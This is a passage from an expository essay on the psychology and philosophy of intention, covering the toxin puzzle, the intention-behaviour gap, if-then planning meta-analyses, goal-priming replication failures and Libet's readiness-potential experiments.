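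The puzzle fits the reductive view quite well. Nora wants to intend to drink the toxin, but she doesn't want to drink it and doesn't expect to, so she meets neither of Audi's conditions. The puzzle is harder for someone who believes in a capacity for choice that desires do not determine, because it is not obvious why Nora can't use that capacity at midnight. Wallace could answer that the capacity is independent of desires but still responds to reasons for acting. He would then have to explain why people can choose against their better judgement but can't choose the toxin. Perhaps this is because there is usually some reason for even a bad choice, such as the taste of a donut, whereas drinking the toxin would achieve nothing.

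But forming an intention for the sake of having it can't always be impossible. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, mentions people who settle a question now so that they can stop thinking about it and get on with something important. Nora might have picked the river on Saturday to get to sleep, but she also had a good reason to run there. Mintoff borrows a harder example from Howard Sobel, who offers someone a nickel for intending to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. Handing it over will gain them nothing and is a slight bother, yet it seems they could form the intention and get the nickel. This may be because the bother is so small. People often do minor things for each other without much of a reason.

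Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, invents a character who could win the million for intending to drink the toxin. Ted is convinced that an evil genius will make him drink any non-fatal toxin that comes near him, unless he is going to drink it intentionally anyway. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it. Ted will be ill tomorrow whatever he does, so he may as well intend to drink the toxin and be paid. He will have no reason to drink it, but no reason to abandon his intention either. Mele thinks Ted can form the intention because, unlike the rest of us, he is not convinced that he won't drink the toxin. On this account, people can't form the intention because they believe they won't drink the toxin, and their lack of a reason to drink it matters because it leads them to that belief.

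Rudy-Hiller agrees that Ted can win but gives a different explanation. He distinguishes a reason that would justify an action from a motive that would explain it. Ted will have no justification for drinking the toxin, but he will have a motive, because he has formed an intention to drink it and has no reason to give it up. People in Nora's position expect not to drink because they can foresee that they will have no such motive. If this is right, Ted's intention can move him to do something he does not otherwise want to do. That would be a clear case of an intention motivating an action the way a desire normally does. It is also an extremely odd case, and a defender of the reductive view could say that Ted must have acquired a desire to drink when he made up his mind.

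### Should the winner drink it?

Some philosophers think that Nora could win by recognising that she should drink the toxin. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that people should judge whole courses of action, not only each act when its time comes. Suppose the million is worth 100 to Nora and the illness costs her 5. If she does not form the intention, she gets 0. If she forms it and drinks, she gets 95. If she forms it and doesn't drink, she gets 100, but she can't choose this as a plan, because if she plans not to drink, she doesn't have the intention. The best course she can choose is the one worth 95, so Gauthier concludes that it will be rational for her to drink tomorrow. If she accepts this tonight, she can form the intention.

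He supports this with a comparison. If the contract allowed it, Nora would be sensible to let someone tie her to a couch overnight with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. But then it seems better just to decide to drink it, which would win the same money without the uncomfortable night.

Levy (2009) replies in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that a rational intention does not make the intended action rational. Tomorrow afternoon Nora will already have the money, so drinking would only bring her a day of pain. She has not promised anyone else that she will drink, and even if we say that she promised herself, the promise was for her own benefit, which she has already received. Levy thinks Gauthier fails to rule out that it is rational for Nora to make herself irrational. The comparison with the couch doesn't help much here, because Nora would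 have no choice left once she was tied down, but she can still choose whether to drink.

Bratman also denies that Nora should drink the toxin, although he believes that earlier intentions affect what it is reasonable to do. According to Rudy-Hiller, Bratman holds that people may form an intention for its side benefits only if they expect that carrying it out will be rational. (Rudy-Hiller thinks Ted's case casts doubt on this.) Bratman adds a condition about regret, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide into two parts: the person would be glad at the end if they stuck to the plan, and would regret it if they did not. Nora would end up ill for nothing if she drank the toxin, but healthy and rich, with nothing to regret, if she didn't. She therefore has no good reason to stick to the plan, and because she can see this at midnight, she can't rationally form the intention to drink.

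The same condition gives the opposite answer on a wet January day when Nora would rather stay on the sofa than go for a run. She will probably be glad in April if she runs, and regret it if she keeps staying at home. Bratman can therefore say that she should stick to her plan even though she most wants to stay on the sofa at that moment.

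## Why do people fail to act on their goals, and what do plans repair?

In a 2002 review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran found that a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not. Only 7% of people who intended not to act acted anyway. In *Implementation intentions*, Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues call people who intend to act but don't "inclined abstainers", and attribute the gap between intention and behaviour mainly to them.

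Sheeran also combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and 82,107 people. Researchers in these studies asked people what they intended to do and later recorded what they did. The average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Intentions therefore explained 28% (0.53 squared) of the variance in behaviour across people.

That figure can reflect a large difference in behavior. Suppose 100 people intend to exercise and 100 do not. If 53 of the intenders exercise and 7 of the others do, the correlation is 0.50 and intentions explain 25% of the variance, yet intenders are more than seven times as likely to exercise. *Beyond the cross‐section* treats explained variance and the share of intenders who fail to act as the two main ways of describing the gap. In this example, 25% explained variance and a 47% failure rate describe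 the same set of people.

Other reviews found a weaker relationship. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reports that intentions explain between 18% and 23% of the variance in behavior. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies, or about 17% of the variance. The share of people who fail to act on their intentions also depends on the group and the measure. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, just over a third of those who intended to exercise regularly did not report doing so. The true share may be higher, since people tend to exaggerate how much they exercise.

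### Do intentions cause behaviour?

A correlation between intentions and behaviour can't show that intentions make people act. Someone who runs every Tuesday will say she intends to run next Tuesday, and she probably will, but her habit could explain both. To test whether intentions affect behaviour, researchers have to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Sheeran collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to either a treatment that strengthened their intentions or a control group, then compared the groups' later behaviour.

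The treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, according to McDermott (2016). Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group typically differ. If scores follow a bell curve, these values mean that the average treated person had a stronger intention to act than about 75% of the control group and did more than about 64% of it. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

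Even if the correlation of 0.53 came entirely from intentions causing behaviour, we should expect behaviour to change less than intentions do. Strengthening intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should then change behaviour by about 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35 standard deviations, and the experiments found 0.36. The close match may be partly luck, because the two reviews covered different studies, and a treatment can also change behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people a skill. Still, the experiments give us little reason to conclude, as Prestwich and colleagues do, that intentions control behaviour less than the correlations had suggested.

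### Why people don't do what they intended

Some people fail to act on their goals because they turn out to be unable to. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less effect on behaviour that people could not fully control. If Nora intends to run three times a week and her employer moves her to evening shifts, she misjudged how feasible her goal was, and it would be odd to blame her volition.

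Others forget, or put something else first. In a 1997 study of breast self-examination, 70% of the women who had intended to examine themselves but hadn't done so said they forgot. In a study of exercise, 45% of those who failed said they were too busy. People gave these reasons afterwards, and forgetting is easier to admit than not caring much, so the percentages may be too high.

People also fail because they never work out what their goal requires. To use a condom, for instance, someone has to buy it, carry it and bring up the subject with a partner. A person who has decided only to "have safe sex" may have done none of this by the time they have sex.

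The 47% therefore includes people whose volition did not fail. Someone who gives up a week's exercise to look after a sick parent counts as an inclined abstainer, just like someone who spent the week on the sofa. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the person still had the goal when the time came to act and, if not, why they gave it up.

### Akrasia and weakness of will

Philosophers have traditionally used the term akrasia for acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. If Nora thinks on Tuesday evening that she ought to run but watches television instead, she is akratic. Many philosophers also call this "weakness of will", but Richard Holton argued in *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999) that weakness of will is instead giving up a resolution too readily. For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed to resist desires that a person expects to have later.

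Suppose Nora resolves on Sunday to run on Tuesday even if it rains. On Tuesday it rains, and she stays at home because she comes to believe that a rest would do her more good. She is weak-willed, because she had resolved to ignore the rain, but she is not akratic, because she is doing what she now thinks best. Holton thinks temptation often works by changing people's judgement about what is best.

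A person can also be akratic without being weak-willed. A smoker may believe that it would be best to stop but never resolve to. Smoking then goes against the smoker's judgement but doesn't break a resolution.

Weakness of will in Holton's sense is a failure of volition, since the person has chosen a goal and fails to stick to it. Akrasia is a failure of volition only when the person had adopted the goal. The smoker has weighed the options and reached a conclusion but has not made it a goal, so the failure comes earlier, in motivation. If Nora gives up her Tuesday run while still believing she should go, she is both akratic and weak-willed. The divided-mind account of self-control may explain how her desire for the sofa overrides her judgment, but it applies equally to the smoker, who had made no resolution.

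Much depends on what counts as reconsidering a resolution "too readily". If Nora discovers on Tuesday that she has a stress fracture, she should cancel the run, and Holton would not call her weak-willed. But the temptation that a resolution was meant to defeat is usually a bad reason to reconsider it. Someone who decides at eleven to stay up after all is making a new choice, but if they had resolved to go to bed at eleven *because* they knew they would want to stay up, it is also a failure of volition.

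Holton also claimed that his account fits what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. Alfred Mele disagreed, and in 2012 Joshua May and Holton published experiments on how people use the phrase. They concluded that neither Holton nor Mele was quite right, because several factors affect whether people call someone weak-willed. That weakens Holton's claim about the phrase, but his distinction is still useful. A survey that asks people what they intend in January and what they did in February cannot show whether they acted against their judgement or changed it.

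### People who find it hard to start

Some people have trouble acting on almost any intention. Julius Kuhl, who revived the distinction between motivation and volition in 1983, called these people state-oriented. They tend to dwell on their situation, such as a recent failure or a decision they have not acted on, while action-oriented people move on to the next step. Kuhl measured the difference with a questionnaire in which people report, for example, whether they have to push themselves to start something they must finish soon or find it easy to get it done.

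In a study Kuhl published in 1981, participants worked on problems that had no solution and then on a new task. State-oriented people did worse at the new task, although they had not become more pessimistic about it. This suggests that lower perceived feasibility did not hold them back, and it supports the idea that people with similar motivation can differ in volition.

The questionnaire provides weaker support. It asks people whether they struggle to start things, so those who say yes would be expected to start fewer things. Kuhl needed a separate explanation of what goes wrong, and he proposed that people hold a difficult intention in memory but don't act on it until a positive feeling enables them to. He and Miguel Kazén reported in 1999 that briefly showing people words related to achievement removed the usual delay in the Stroop task. But that delay in naming a colour lasts a fraction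 of a second, and it would take much more evidence to show that the same process explains why someone puts off a tax return for months.

The difficulty can be far more severe after brain damage. Abulia is a marked loss of spontaneous speech and action, which can follow injury to the frontal lobes or the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. A patient may sit for hours doing nothing, yet answer when asked a question. Clinicians usually call milder forms apathy, which they often define as a loss of "motivation", meaning something broader than the selection of goals.

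These patients would be good evidence that wanting and starting are separate if they wanted things as much as anyone else but could not start pursuing them. Their answers to questions show that they can understand and act, but not that they wanted to do anything before someone spoke to them. Some report that their minds are empty. The neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois argued in 2006 that apathy has several forms, in which patients may lose the link between emotion and behaviour, the ability to plan, or the ability to activate themselves.

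In 2013, Robert Adam and colleagues described a man who had become severely apathetic after damage to part of the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. In an experiment, he responded unusually little to rewards. A drug that acts on the dopamine system made him more responsive to reward and less apathetic. He seems to have had trouble starting to act at least partly because he had trouble wanting things. A clear dissociation between wanting and starting would require a patient who ranks outcomes as other people do, says that they want one of them and knows how to get it, but still does not begin.

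### How an if-then plan works

When Nora comes home on Tuesday, she has to remember that she meant to run, recognise that now is the time, decide what to do first, and do it despite the temptation to sit down. Her implementation intention, "If I come home from work on a Tuesday, I will put on my running shoes before I sit down", lets her do much of this in advance. In Gollwitzer's theory, the if-part makes the situation easier to notice, and the then-part makes the response start without further deliberation.

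Henk Aarts, Ap Dijksterhuis and Cees Midden tested the if-part in 1999. They gave participants the goal of collecting a coupon from a nearby room on their way out of the building, and told them what they would see on the way. Half of the participants planned how they would collect the coupon, while the other half, according to Prestwich and colleagues, planned how they would spend it.

Everyone then did a seemingly unrelated task, deciding whether strings of letters were words, as in the study of mental contrasting. Some of the words named features of the route to the room, such as "corridor" and "swing-door". People who had planned how to collect the coupon recognised these words faster than the others did, which suggests that the route was more active in their memory. Afterwards, 80% of the planners collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the control group. Faster recognition of the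 words statistically accounted for the plan's effect on whether people collected the coupon.

The control group had the same goal and also made a plan, so planning in general can't explain the result. But people who planned how to collect the coupon also spent more time thinking about the corridor, and this rehearsal might have made the words familiar and the errand hard to forget. The researchers also did not vary how active the route was in memory independently of the plan, so the analysis is weaker evidence about how the plan helped than about whether it did.

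Later experiments make the mechanism more plausible. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer's *Goal Implementation* describes one in which people with a plan reacted faster to the cue they had specified but were no more likely to react to similar, inappropriate cues. They had become better at detecting the cue, not just readier to respond to anything.

To study the then-part of an if-then plan, Veronika Brandstätter and colleagues asked people to press a button whenever a number appeared on a screen, but not when a letter did. Some also planned to press especially fast if they saw a 3. They did press especially fast for the 3, even while doing a second task, and it made no difference whether that task was easy or hard. This suggests that they didn't need to think before responding to the 3, because a hard second task should then have slowed them down.

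Ute Bayer and colleagues had people sort shapes into round and angular, and some of them also planned to respond particularly fast to a triangle. When a triangle flashed up too briefly to see consciously, the planners responded faster to the angular shape that followed. People who had only the goal of sorting the shapes did not. The planners had consciously adopted their goal and made their plan, so this differs from pursuing a goal without knowing it.

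Gollwitzer's theory draws substantially on Ach's idea that an occasion can set off an action, and it fits Ach's law of specific determination. But Gollwitzer gives the link between occasion and action a narrower role than Ach did. A goal intention alone does not create this link, so a person who has only a goal must still find an opportunity and make an effort to act.

### What plans help with

Plans seem to help most when people might otherwise forget a single action or miss a brief opportunity. In the 1997 study of breast self-examination, 64% of women who had formed an implementation intention examined themselves, compared with 14% of the control group. In a study of actions that had to be done within a limited time, the figures were 70% with a plan and 33% without.

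The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* describes a study that measured behavior better, using medical records instead of asking people what they had done. In 2000, Sheeran and Sheina Orbell asked women at a rural English medical practice to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Within three months, 92% of them had attended, compared with 69% of the control group. However, the study included only 114 women, and they were probably keener than average, because half of those who received the questionnaire had not returned it.

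Planning can have much smaller effects when researchers approach people who haven't volunteered. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats. Callers asked some of them whether they intended to vote, then what time they would go, where they would come from and what they would be doing beforehand. According to official records, 43.8% of the people assigned to these calls voted, compared with 42.9% of those assigned to no call.

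Many people never answered the phone, but the call raised turnout by an estimated 4.1 percentage points among those who did. The effect was 9.1 points in households with one eligible voter and not significant in larger households, perhaps because people who live together already discuss when they will vote. The control group received no call, so some of the effect could have come from being reminded of the election.

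A repeated activity such as Nora's running is harder to plan. *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* reports an experiment with 877 members of a private gym. Some planned the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks, and others recorded when they had exercised in the past two. Planning did not increase attendance, perhaps because a plan for Tuesday at six covers only the start of one session, and a person who intends to exercise regularly has to start many times.

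Another explanation is that these members had not made if-then plans. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, argue that a proper plan needs a cue that the person will perceive and a response they can carry out at once. "Going for a run on Thursday at 6pm" has neither, because Nora may not notice that it is six o'clock, and she has to change her clothes before she can run. Seeing her shoes by the door when she comes home would be a better cue. This reading of the theory is sensible, but it also makes the theory easier to defend, since critics may be told that any plan that failed was the wrong kind.

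### How large is the effect?

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests with over 8,000 participants in total. Adding a plan to a goal had an average benefit of d = 0.65, beyond any benefit of the goal itself.

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended the analysis to 642 tests. The effects on thinking, feeling and behaviour ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, with the smallest effect on behaviour. The Behavioral Scientist gives the overall average as 0.36, along with two estimates that correct for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish studies that worked and leave out those that did not.

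The table shows what each estimate would mean if 50 out of 100 people acted on their goal without a plan. The conversion assumes that people's readiness to act follows a bell curve.

| Estimate | d | People out of 100 who act with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 94 tests, published 2006 | 0.65 | 74 |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64 |
| Behaviour only | 0.27 | 61 |
| All outcomes, trim-and-fill correction | 0.35 | 64 |
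| All outcomes, robust Bayesian correction | 0.15 | 56 |

Trim-and-fill checks whether small studies with disappointing results are rarer than small studies with impressive ones, which suggests that some studies are missing. It then adds estimates of the missing results and recalculates the average. The robust Bayesian method compares many assumptions about how results came to be published and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. Its lower estimate is probably more trustworthy, because trim-and-fill tends to correct too little when researchers mainly publish statistically significant results. The Bayesian range was 0.08 to 0.22, so a small benefit remains after correction. This estimate covers all outcomes together, and the effect on behaviour alone might be smaller.

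Smaller reviews point the same way. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an effect of 0.31 across 42 studies. It also cites an average of 0.54 from a meta-analysis of earlier meta-analyses, but combining reviews does not remove a bias that those reviews share. Melum and Martiny-Huenger found 12 comparisons that met their strict definition of if-then planning for eating fruit and vegetables. Adults with a plan said they ate 0.29 of a portion more per day, or about 23 grams. That increase is small for one person, but large given that the plan takes only a sentence to write down.

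The large meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues supports the claim that the form of the plan matters, since plans in an if-then format had an average effect of 0.43. But Melum and Martiny-Huenger point out that Sheeran and colleagues could classify a plan only if they could find its wording, which favours laboratory studies in which the experimenter supplies the plan. People may have done better in those studies because the tasks were simple.

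### Do plans work without motivation?

Plans help more when people care about the goal. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects among highly motivated participants. In an earlier study by Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, people with a strong goal intention benefited greatly from a plan, while people with a weak intention did not. *Self-regulatory Problems* describes a 2002 study in which plans helped more with personal projects that matched people's interests and values than with projects they had taken on because of social pressure.

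This is what we would expect if plans help people carry out goals they already have. If planning worked by making people want the goal more, it should also be able to help people with weak goals, whose motivation has more room to increase. *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*, by Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, describes the standard experiment, which tries to hold motivation constant. One group forms a goal, such as doing well on a maths test, and another forms the same goal and a plan for pursuing it. Webb and Sheeran reported in 2008 that making such plans had little effect on how strongly people held the goal or how confident they were of achieving it. Some plans are exceptions. For example, a person can plan to say "I can solve this" at the start of each maths problem to try to make success seem more feasible.

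Even so, a sceptic who thinks people only ever weigh options can explain why plans help more when the goal is strong. A plan may just be a good reminder. Suppose it raises the chance that Nora notices an opportunity from 50% to 80%, and that she then weighs her options as usual. If her goal is strong, she takes 90% of the opportunities she notices, so the plan raises her chance of acting from 45% to 72%. If her goal is weak, she takes 10% of them, so the plan raises her chance from 5% to 8%. The plan adds 27 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second, even though it only makes her more likely to notice the opportunity.

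Even if the sceptic is right, how much Nora wants the marathon does not by itself determine whether she acts, because she can want it just as much in both cases and be more likely to run in one of them. Noticing opportunities is part of volition. The sceptic can still deny that anything other than weighing takes place once she has noticed one.

The experiments with the number 3 and the hidden triangle count against that, since people seem to have responded too automatically to be comparing options. But they had no reason not to press the button. When Nora gets home, she has several minutes between seeing her shoes and starting to run, and throughout that time she could choose the comfortable sofa instead.

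Experiments on distraction resemble her situation more closely. Frank Wieber and colleagues gave children aged five to eight a task while something more attractive competed for their attention. Some children resolved, "I will ignore distractions!", and others resolved, "If a distraction comes up, then I will ignore it." The children with the if-then plan coped better with moderately and highly attractive distractions. It is less plausible here that the plan worked as a reminder, because the children hardly needed help noticing an attractive distraction, and both groups had already resolved to ignore it.

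## Can a person pursue a goal without knowing it?

Participants in the planning experiments knew what they were trying to do, even when a hidden triangle sped up their responses. People often pursue a goal without thinking about it, as Nora does when she thinks about dinner during a run. It is much less clear whether anyone can pursue a goal they could not name if asked.

Psychologists have mainly studied this question by trying to give people a goal without their noticing. People debating it also often cite evidence from brain activity before voluntary movements and from patients with a hand that acts against their wishes.

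### Words about success

The best-known experiments appeared in 2001, in a paper by John Bargh, Peter Gollwitzer and three colleagues. In one, 78 participants began with a word-search puzzle. Some searched for words about achievement, such as "win", "compete" and "succeed", and others for neutral words, such as "ranch", "carpet" and "river". Everyone then did another word search. Those who had seen the achievement words found significantly more words, and the researchers concluded that the first puzzle had activated an unconscious goal of performing well.

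The first puzzle might instead have just put the idea of success into people's minds. Bargh and colleagues reasoned that a goal should get stronger until the person reaches it, so they had some participants draw their family tree for five minutes between the puzzles. For them, the effect more than doubled. In other experiments, people who had seen achievement words were more likely to keep working after being told to stop and to return to an interrupted puzzle, much as Ovsiankina's participants had returned to their plasticine.

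These people could see the words, but when questioned afterwards, they didn't think the first puzzle had affected how they did on the second. So they were unaware of an influence on them, which is different from being unaware of a goal. They all knew they were trying to find words, and there is no reason to think they lacked agentive awareness of searching for them. The experiments didn't test whether they could reflect on their goals. At most, they didn't know they had a further goal of doing especially well. Even that is uncertain, because someone who reads "win" and "succeed" might consciously decide to try hard and later sincerely deny that the words influenced them.

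### The "unconscious will"

In *The Unconscious Will*, Custers and Aarts (2010) proposed a theory of both motivation and volition to explain how people could pursue goals unconsciously. They accept the usual view that people adopt a goal if it seems attainable and desirable, but deny that assessing either requires consciousness. On their account, the idea of an outcome prepares the actions that a person has learned to associate with it. Someone who thinks of picking up a cup of coffee, for example, doesn't need to work out which muscles to use. If the person also associates the outcome with something pleasant, this association acts as a reward signal and leads them to make an effort.

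People who can see the words might form a conscious intention when they read them, so Custers and Aarts put more weight on experiments with subliminal primes, which appear too briefly or faintly for people to see consciously. In one experiment, people drank more during a taste test after being shown subliminal words about drinking.

In another experiment, participants could earn money by squeezing a handgrip. Before each squeeze, a picture of a coin showed whether they could earn a pound or a penny. They squeezed harder for the pound, even when the picture was subliminal, so that they had no phenomenal consciousness of the coin. This suggests that people can adjust their effort to a reward they have not consciously seen, which is important for theories of how people assess desirability. But the participants knew that they were squeezing to earn money, so their goal was conscious.

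Custers and Aarts also report that people who work harder after subliminal priming tend to say they were more motivated, but that the primes don't change how motivated people say they were. They infer that the primes don't work by making people conscious of being motivated. However, an effect on these reports could be too small to detect. Suppose a prime increases effort by 0.4 standard deviations, and effort and reported motivation have a correlation of 0.3. If the prime affected the reports only to the extent that this correlation implies, it would raise them by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 standard deviations. An experimenter would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

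*The Selfish Goal* (Huang and Bargh, 2014) made the stronger claim that an active goal can steer a person's thinking and behaviour towards its own completion, even against the person's overall interests, and that conscious goal pursuit evolved from unconscious forms. Srinivasan's reply, *Are there really autonomous "unconscious" goals that drive behavior?* (2014), described the control of action as a hierarchy in which lower levels operate within higher ones, and placed conscious goals at the higher levels. This fits the word-search experiments well, because if people did try harder without realising it, they did so while pursuing a goal they had consciously accepted from the experimenter.

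### Do the priming effects hold up?

In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated the basic word-search experiment and the version with a delay. Bargh no longer had most of the original materials, so they designed new puzzles from the published description. Each student took a folded, taped puzzle out of a box so that the experimenter would not know which words it contained.

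In the first experiment, the researchers analysed results from 98 students. Those who had seen achievement words found an average of 17.8 of the 30 words, and the others found 19.4. In the second experiment, 66 students drew their family tree between the puzzles, and the averages were 19.28 and 19.29. Harris and colleagues had excluded four students who worked out what the achievement words were for, so a few people notice the connection.

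The original effect was estimated at d = 0.70. If that were its true size, the first replication would have had a 93% chance of detecting it and the second 80%, so both would have failed only about 1.4% of the time. Either could easily have missed an effect of 0.20. But the 95% confidence interval in the first experiment ran from −0.64 to 0.15, which is compatible with at most a very small benefit.

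Bargh suggested that the result might depend on having the experimenter in the room, which Harris and colleagues had not done. They replied that other researchers had reported similar effects in online experiments. They also pointed out a possible flaw in the original design, which apparently used only one priming puzzle for each group. If the achievement puzzle and the later puzzles all had many words along the same diagonal, the achievement group might have gotten useful practice. Harris and colleagues avoided this by using five layouts for each group.

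Other attempts to replicate research on goal priming have also failed. For example, FORRT's *Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments* records a 2015 replication that found a nonsignificant difference in the opposite direction from the original.

The case for priming rests mostly on the large number of studies that found an effect. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2022) combined 359 studies of how words and images affect what people do. On average, people behaved more in line with the prime, with an effect size of d = 0.38. The table shows how this estimate changes under several corrections for bias and when only some of the studies are included.

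| Estimate | d |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.38 |
| Achievement, intelligence and efficacy primes | 0.30 |
| Severe bias against non-significant results | 0.28 |
| PEESE correction for small studies | 0.20 |
| Severe bias against everything except significant positive results | 0.06 |
| Preregistered studies (13 effects) | 0.02 |
| PET correction for small studies | −0.02 |

Small studies tend to report larger effects, so PET and PEESE estimate how the effect changes with a study's precision and extrapolate to a study with no sampling error. PET assumes a straight line and PEESE a curve. Dai and colleagues prefer the PEESE estimate because PET can perform poorly when studies differ greatly from one another, as these do.

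The two estimates for severe bias rest on different assumptions about which studies researchers leave unpublished. Dai and colleagues assume that researchers publish significant results in either direction, and point out that the studies they collected include negative effects. But some small studies will find negative effects by chance, and a researcher who expects achievement words to improve performance has more reason to publish an improvement than a decline. The estimate of 0.06 therefore deserves more weight than Dai and colleagues give it.

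Still, there is some evidence of a real effect. Dai and colleagues used another method that assumed significant results were 10,000 times as likely to be published as other results, and the corrected average effect remained above zero. They also found that primes closely connected to a behaviour or goal had less effect when experimenters had made the behaviour less valuable to participants. We would expect this if the primes activated a goal, but it is harder to explain if participants were just copying an idea they had read.

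Even if the effect is real, it might not be unconscious. Participants could consciously see the prime in 83% of the studies, and only 37% used a series of increasingly specific questions to find out whether participants had guessed the prime's purpose.

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, argues in Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) that a meta-analysis can't make up for unreliable studies. If researchers tried several analyses and published the ones that worked, the average of their results is unreliable too. The objection is serious because the methods in the table mainly correct for missing studies and can't recover analyses that nobody reported.

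Research in workplaces has produced more promising results, but the significant ones come disproportionately from one research group. In *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (2023), Gary Latham and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.44 for achievement primes. In the study that started this work, some of the 80 employees saw a picture of a runner winning a race, and they performed better than those who did not. In Replication Index's *Gary Latham*, Schimmack found that 78% of the results from Latham and his collaborators were significant, compared with 24% of those from everyone else.

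Latham told Schimmack that all his priming studies had worked, probably because he ran pilot studies first. Pilot studies can help a researcher choose a better picture or task, but they don't remove chance variation. In the original study and two smaller repetitions, the t-statistics, which measure a difference relative to its uncertainty, were 2.23, 2.23 and 2.04. Schimmack calculated that three independent studies would produce values this similar only about 1% of the time. In four later experiments, the average effect among participants who saw a picture but received no feedback on their performance was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.36.

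In Replication Index's *Individual Differences Do Not Salvage The Priming Train Wreck* (2026), Schimmack accepts that many failed studies were too small to rule out weak effects, or effects on only some people, and he does not conclude that goal priming never happens. That seems right, but the claim that unconscious goals direct much of everyday life requires evidence of more than a weak effect on some people.

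### When does a decision begin?

Custers and Aarts introduce their theory with a 1983 experiment in which Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, without planning when. The participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face about every two and a half seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of the urge, decision or intention to move. Libet treated these three words as interchangeable, although someone can have an urge to move without deciding to.

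Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in 1965. It began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported becoming aware of their decision only about 200 milliseconds before they moved. If the potential marks the decision, people decided to move about 350 milliseconds before they were aware of deciding.

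Libet's participants knew that their goal was to move at some point, and they had agentive awareness of moving. They were also reflecting on their urges, because the experimenter had asked them to. At most, they lacked phenomenal consciousness of deciding for about a third of a second. This bears on whether the momentary acts that philosophers call volitions can start unconsciously, but much less on whether someone can pursue a goal for weeks without knowing it.

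It is also doubtful that the readiness potential marks a decision. The electrical signal from a single movement is very noisy, so Libet aligned the recordings of about forty movements at the moment each began and averaged them. Bayne reports Mele's objection that the average includes only cases in which the person moved. If the same build-up often happens without a movement, it may reflect an urge or a general inclination to move.

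Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a more radical explanation in 2012. They suggested that brain activity in this task drifts up and down at random, and that a person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. In their model, activity changes from moment to moment like this:

change in activity = constant input − leak × current activity + random noise

The constant input comes from the instruction to move at some point. The leak pulls activity back down, and the pull strengthens as activity rises, so activity tends to settle just below the threshold. Eventually a random fluctuation pushes it over the threshold, and the person moves.

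A coin-tossing game shows why this would produce a gradual build-up in the average. Suppose Nora starts at zero, adds 1 for heads, subtracts 1 for tails, and stops when she reaches 3. Every game must end with two heads. She can reach 3 only from 2, and she can reach 2 only from 1, because a total of 3 would already have ended the game. If she lines up many games by their final toss and averages her totals, the average seems to climb steadily towards 3, even though the coin was fair and nothing earlier in the game determined when it would end.

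If the readiness potential arises in the same way, its start does not mark an unconscious decision. The brain is committed to moving only when activity crosses the threshold, which may be close to when people say they decided. Schurger's team tested this by sometimes interrupting participants with a click and asking them to move as soon as they heard it. The fastest responses tended to follow a slow build-up that had begun before the click. Participants couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they didn't know when it would come. This supports the model, although it doesn't prove that every part of the readiness potential comes from random fluctuations.

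Later experiments also make it harder to treat the readiness potential as a final decision. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues trained a computer to detect the potential as it happened and signal participants to stop. People could often cancel a movement after the potential had begun, but not in roughly the last 200 milliseconds before the movement. The reported time of the decision is also uncertain. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham found that when a late beep misled people into thinking they had pressed a button later than they had, they also reported a later decision to press it. They seem to have inferred the time of their decision partly from what happened afterwards.

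In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with choices that mattered by asking participants to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice could determine which charity received $1,000, while in others both charities would get the same amount regardless. The researchers found a readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but little or none before the important ones. This makes it hard to apply Libet's result to decisions in general, because his participants had almost no reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than another.

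Some researchers still interpret Libet's result as he did. A recent review of muscle strength, *Enhancing human strength via neural modulation*, describes it as part of "compelling evidence" that voluntary actions may start unconsciously. The review also cites brain activity two to three seconds before people report an intention. But activity that makes one option more likely is not yet a decision to take it. In a 2008 brain-scanning study, researchers could predict several seconds in advance which of two buttons people would press, but they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

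### A hand that acts by itself

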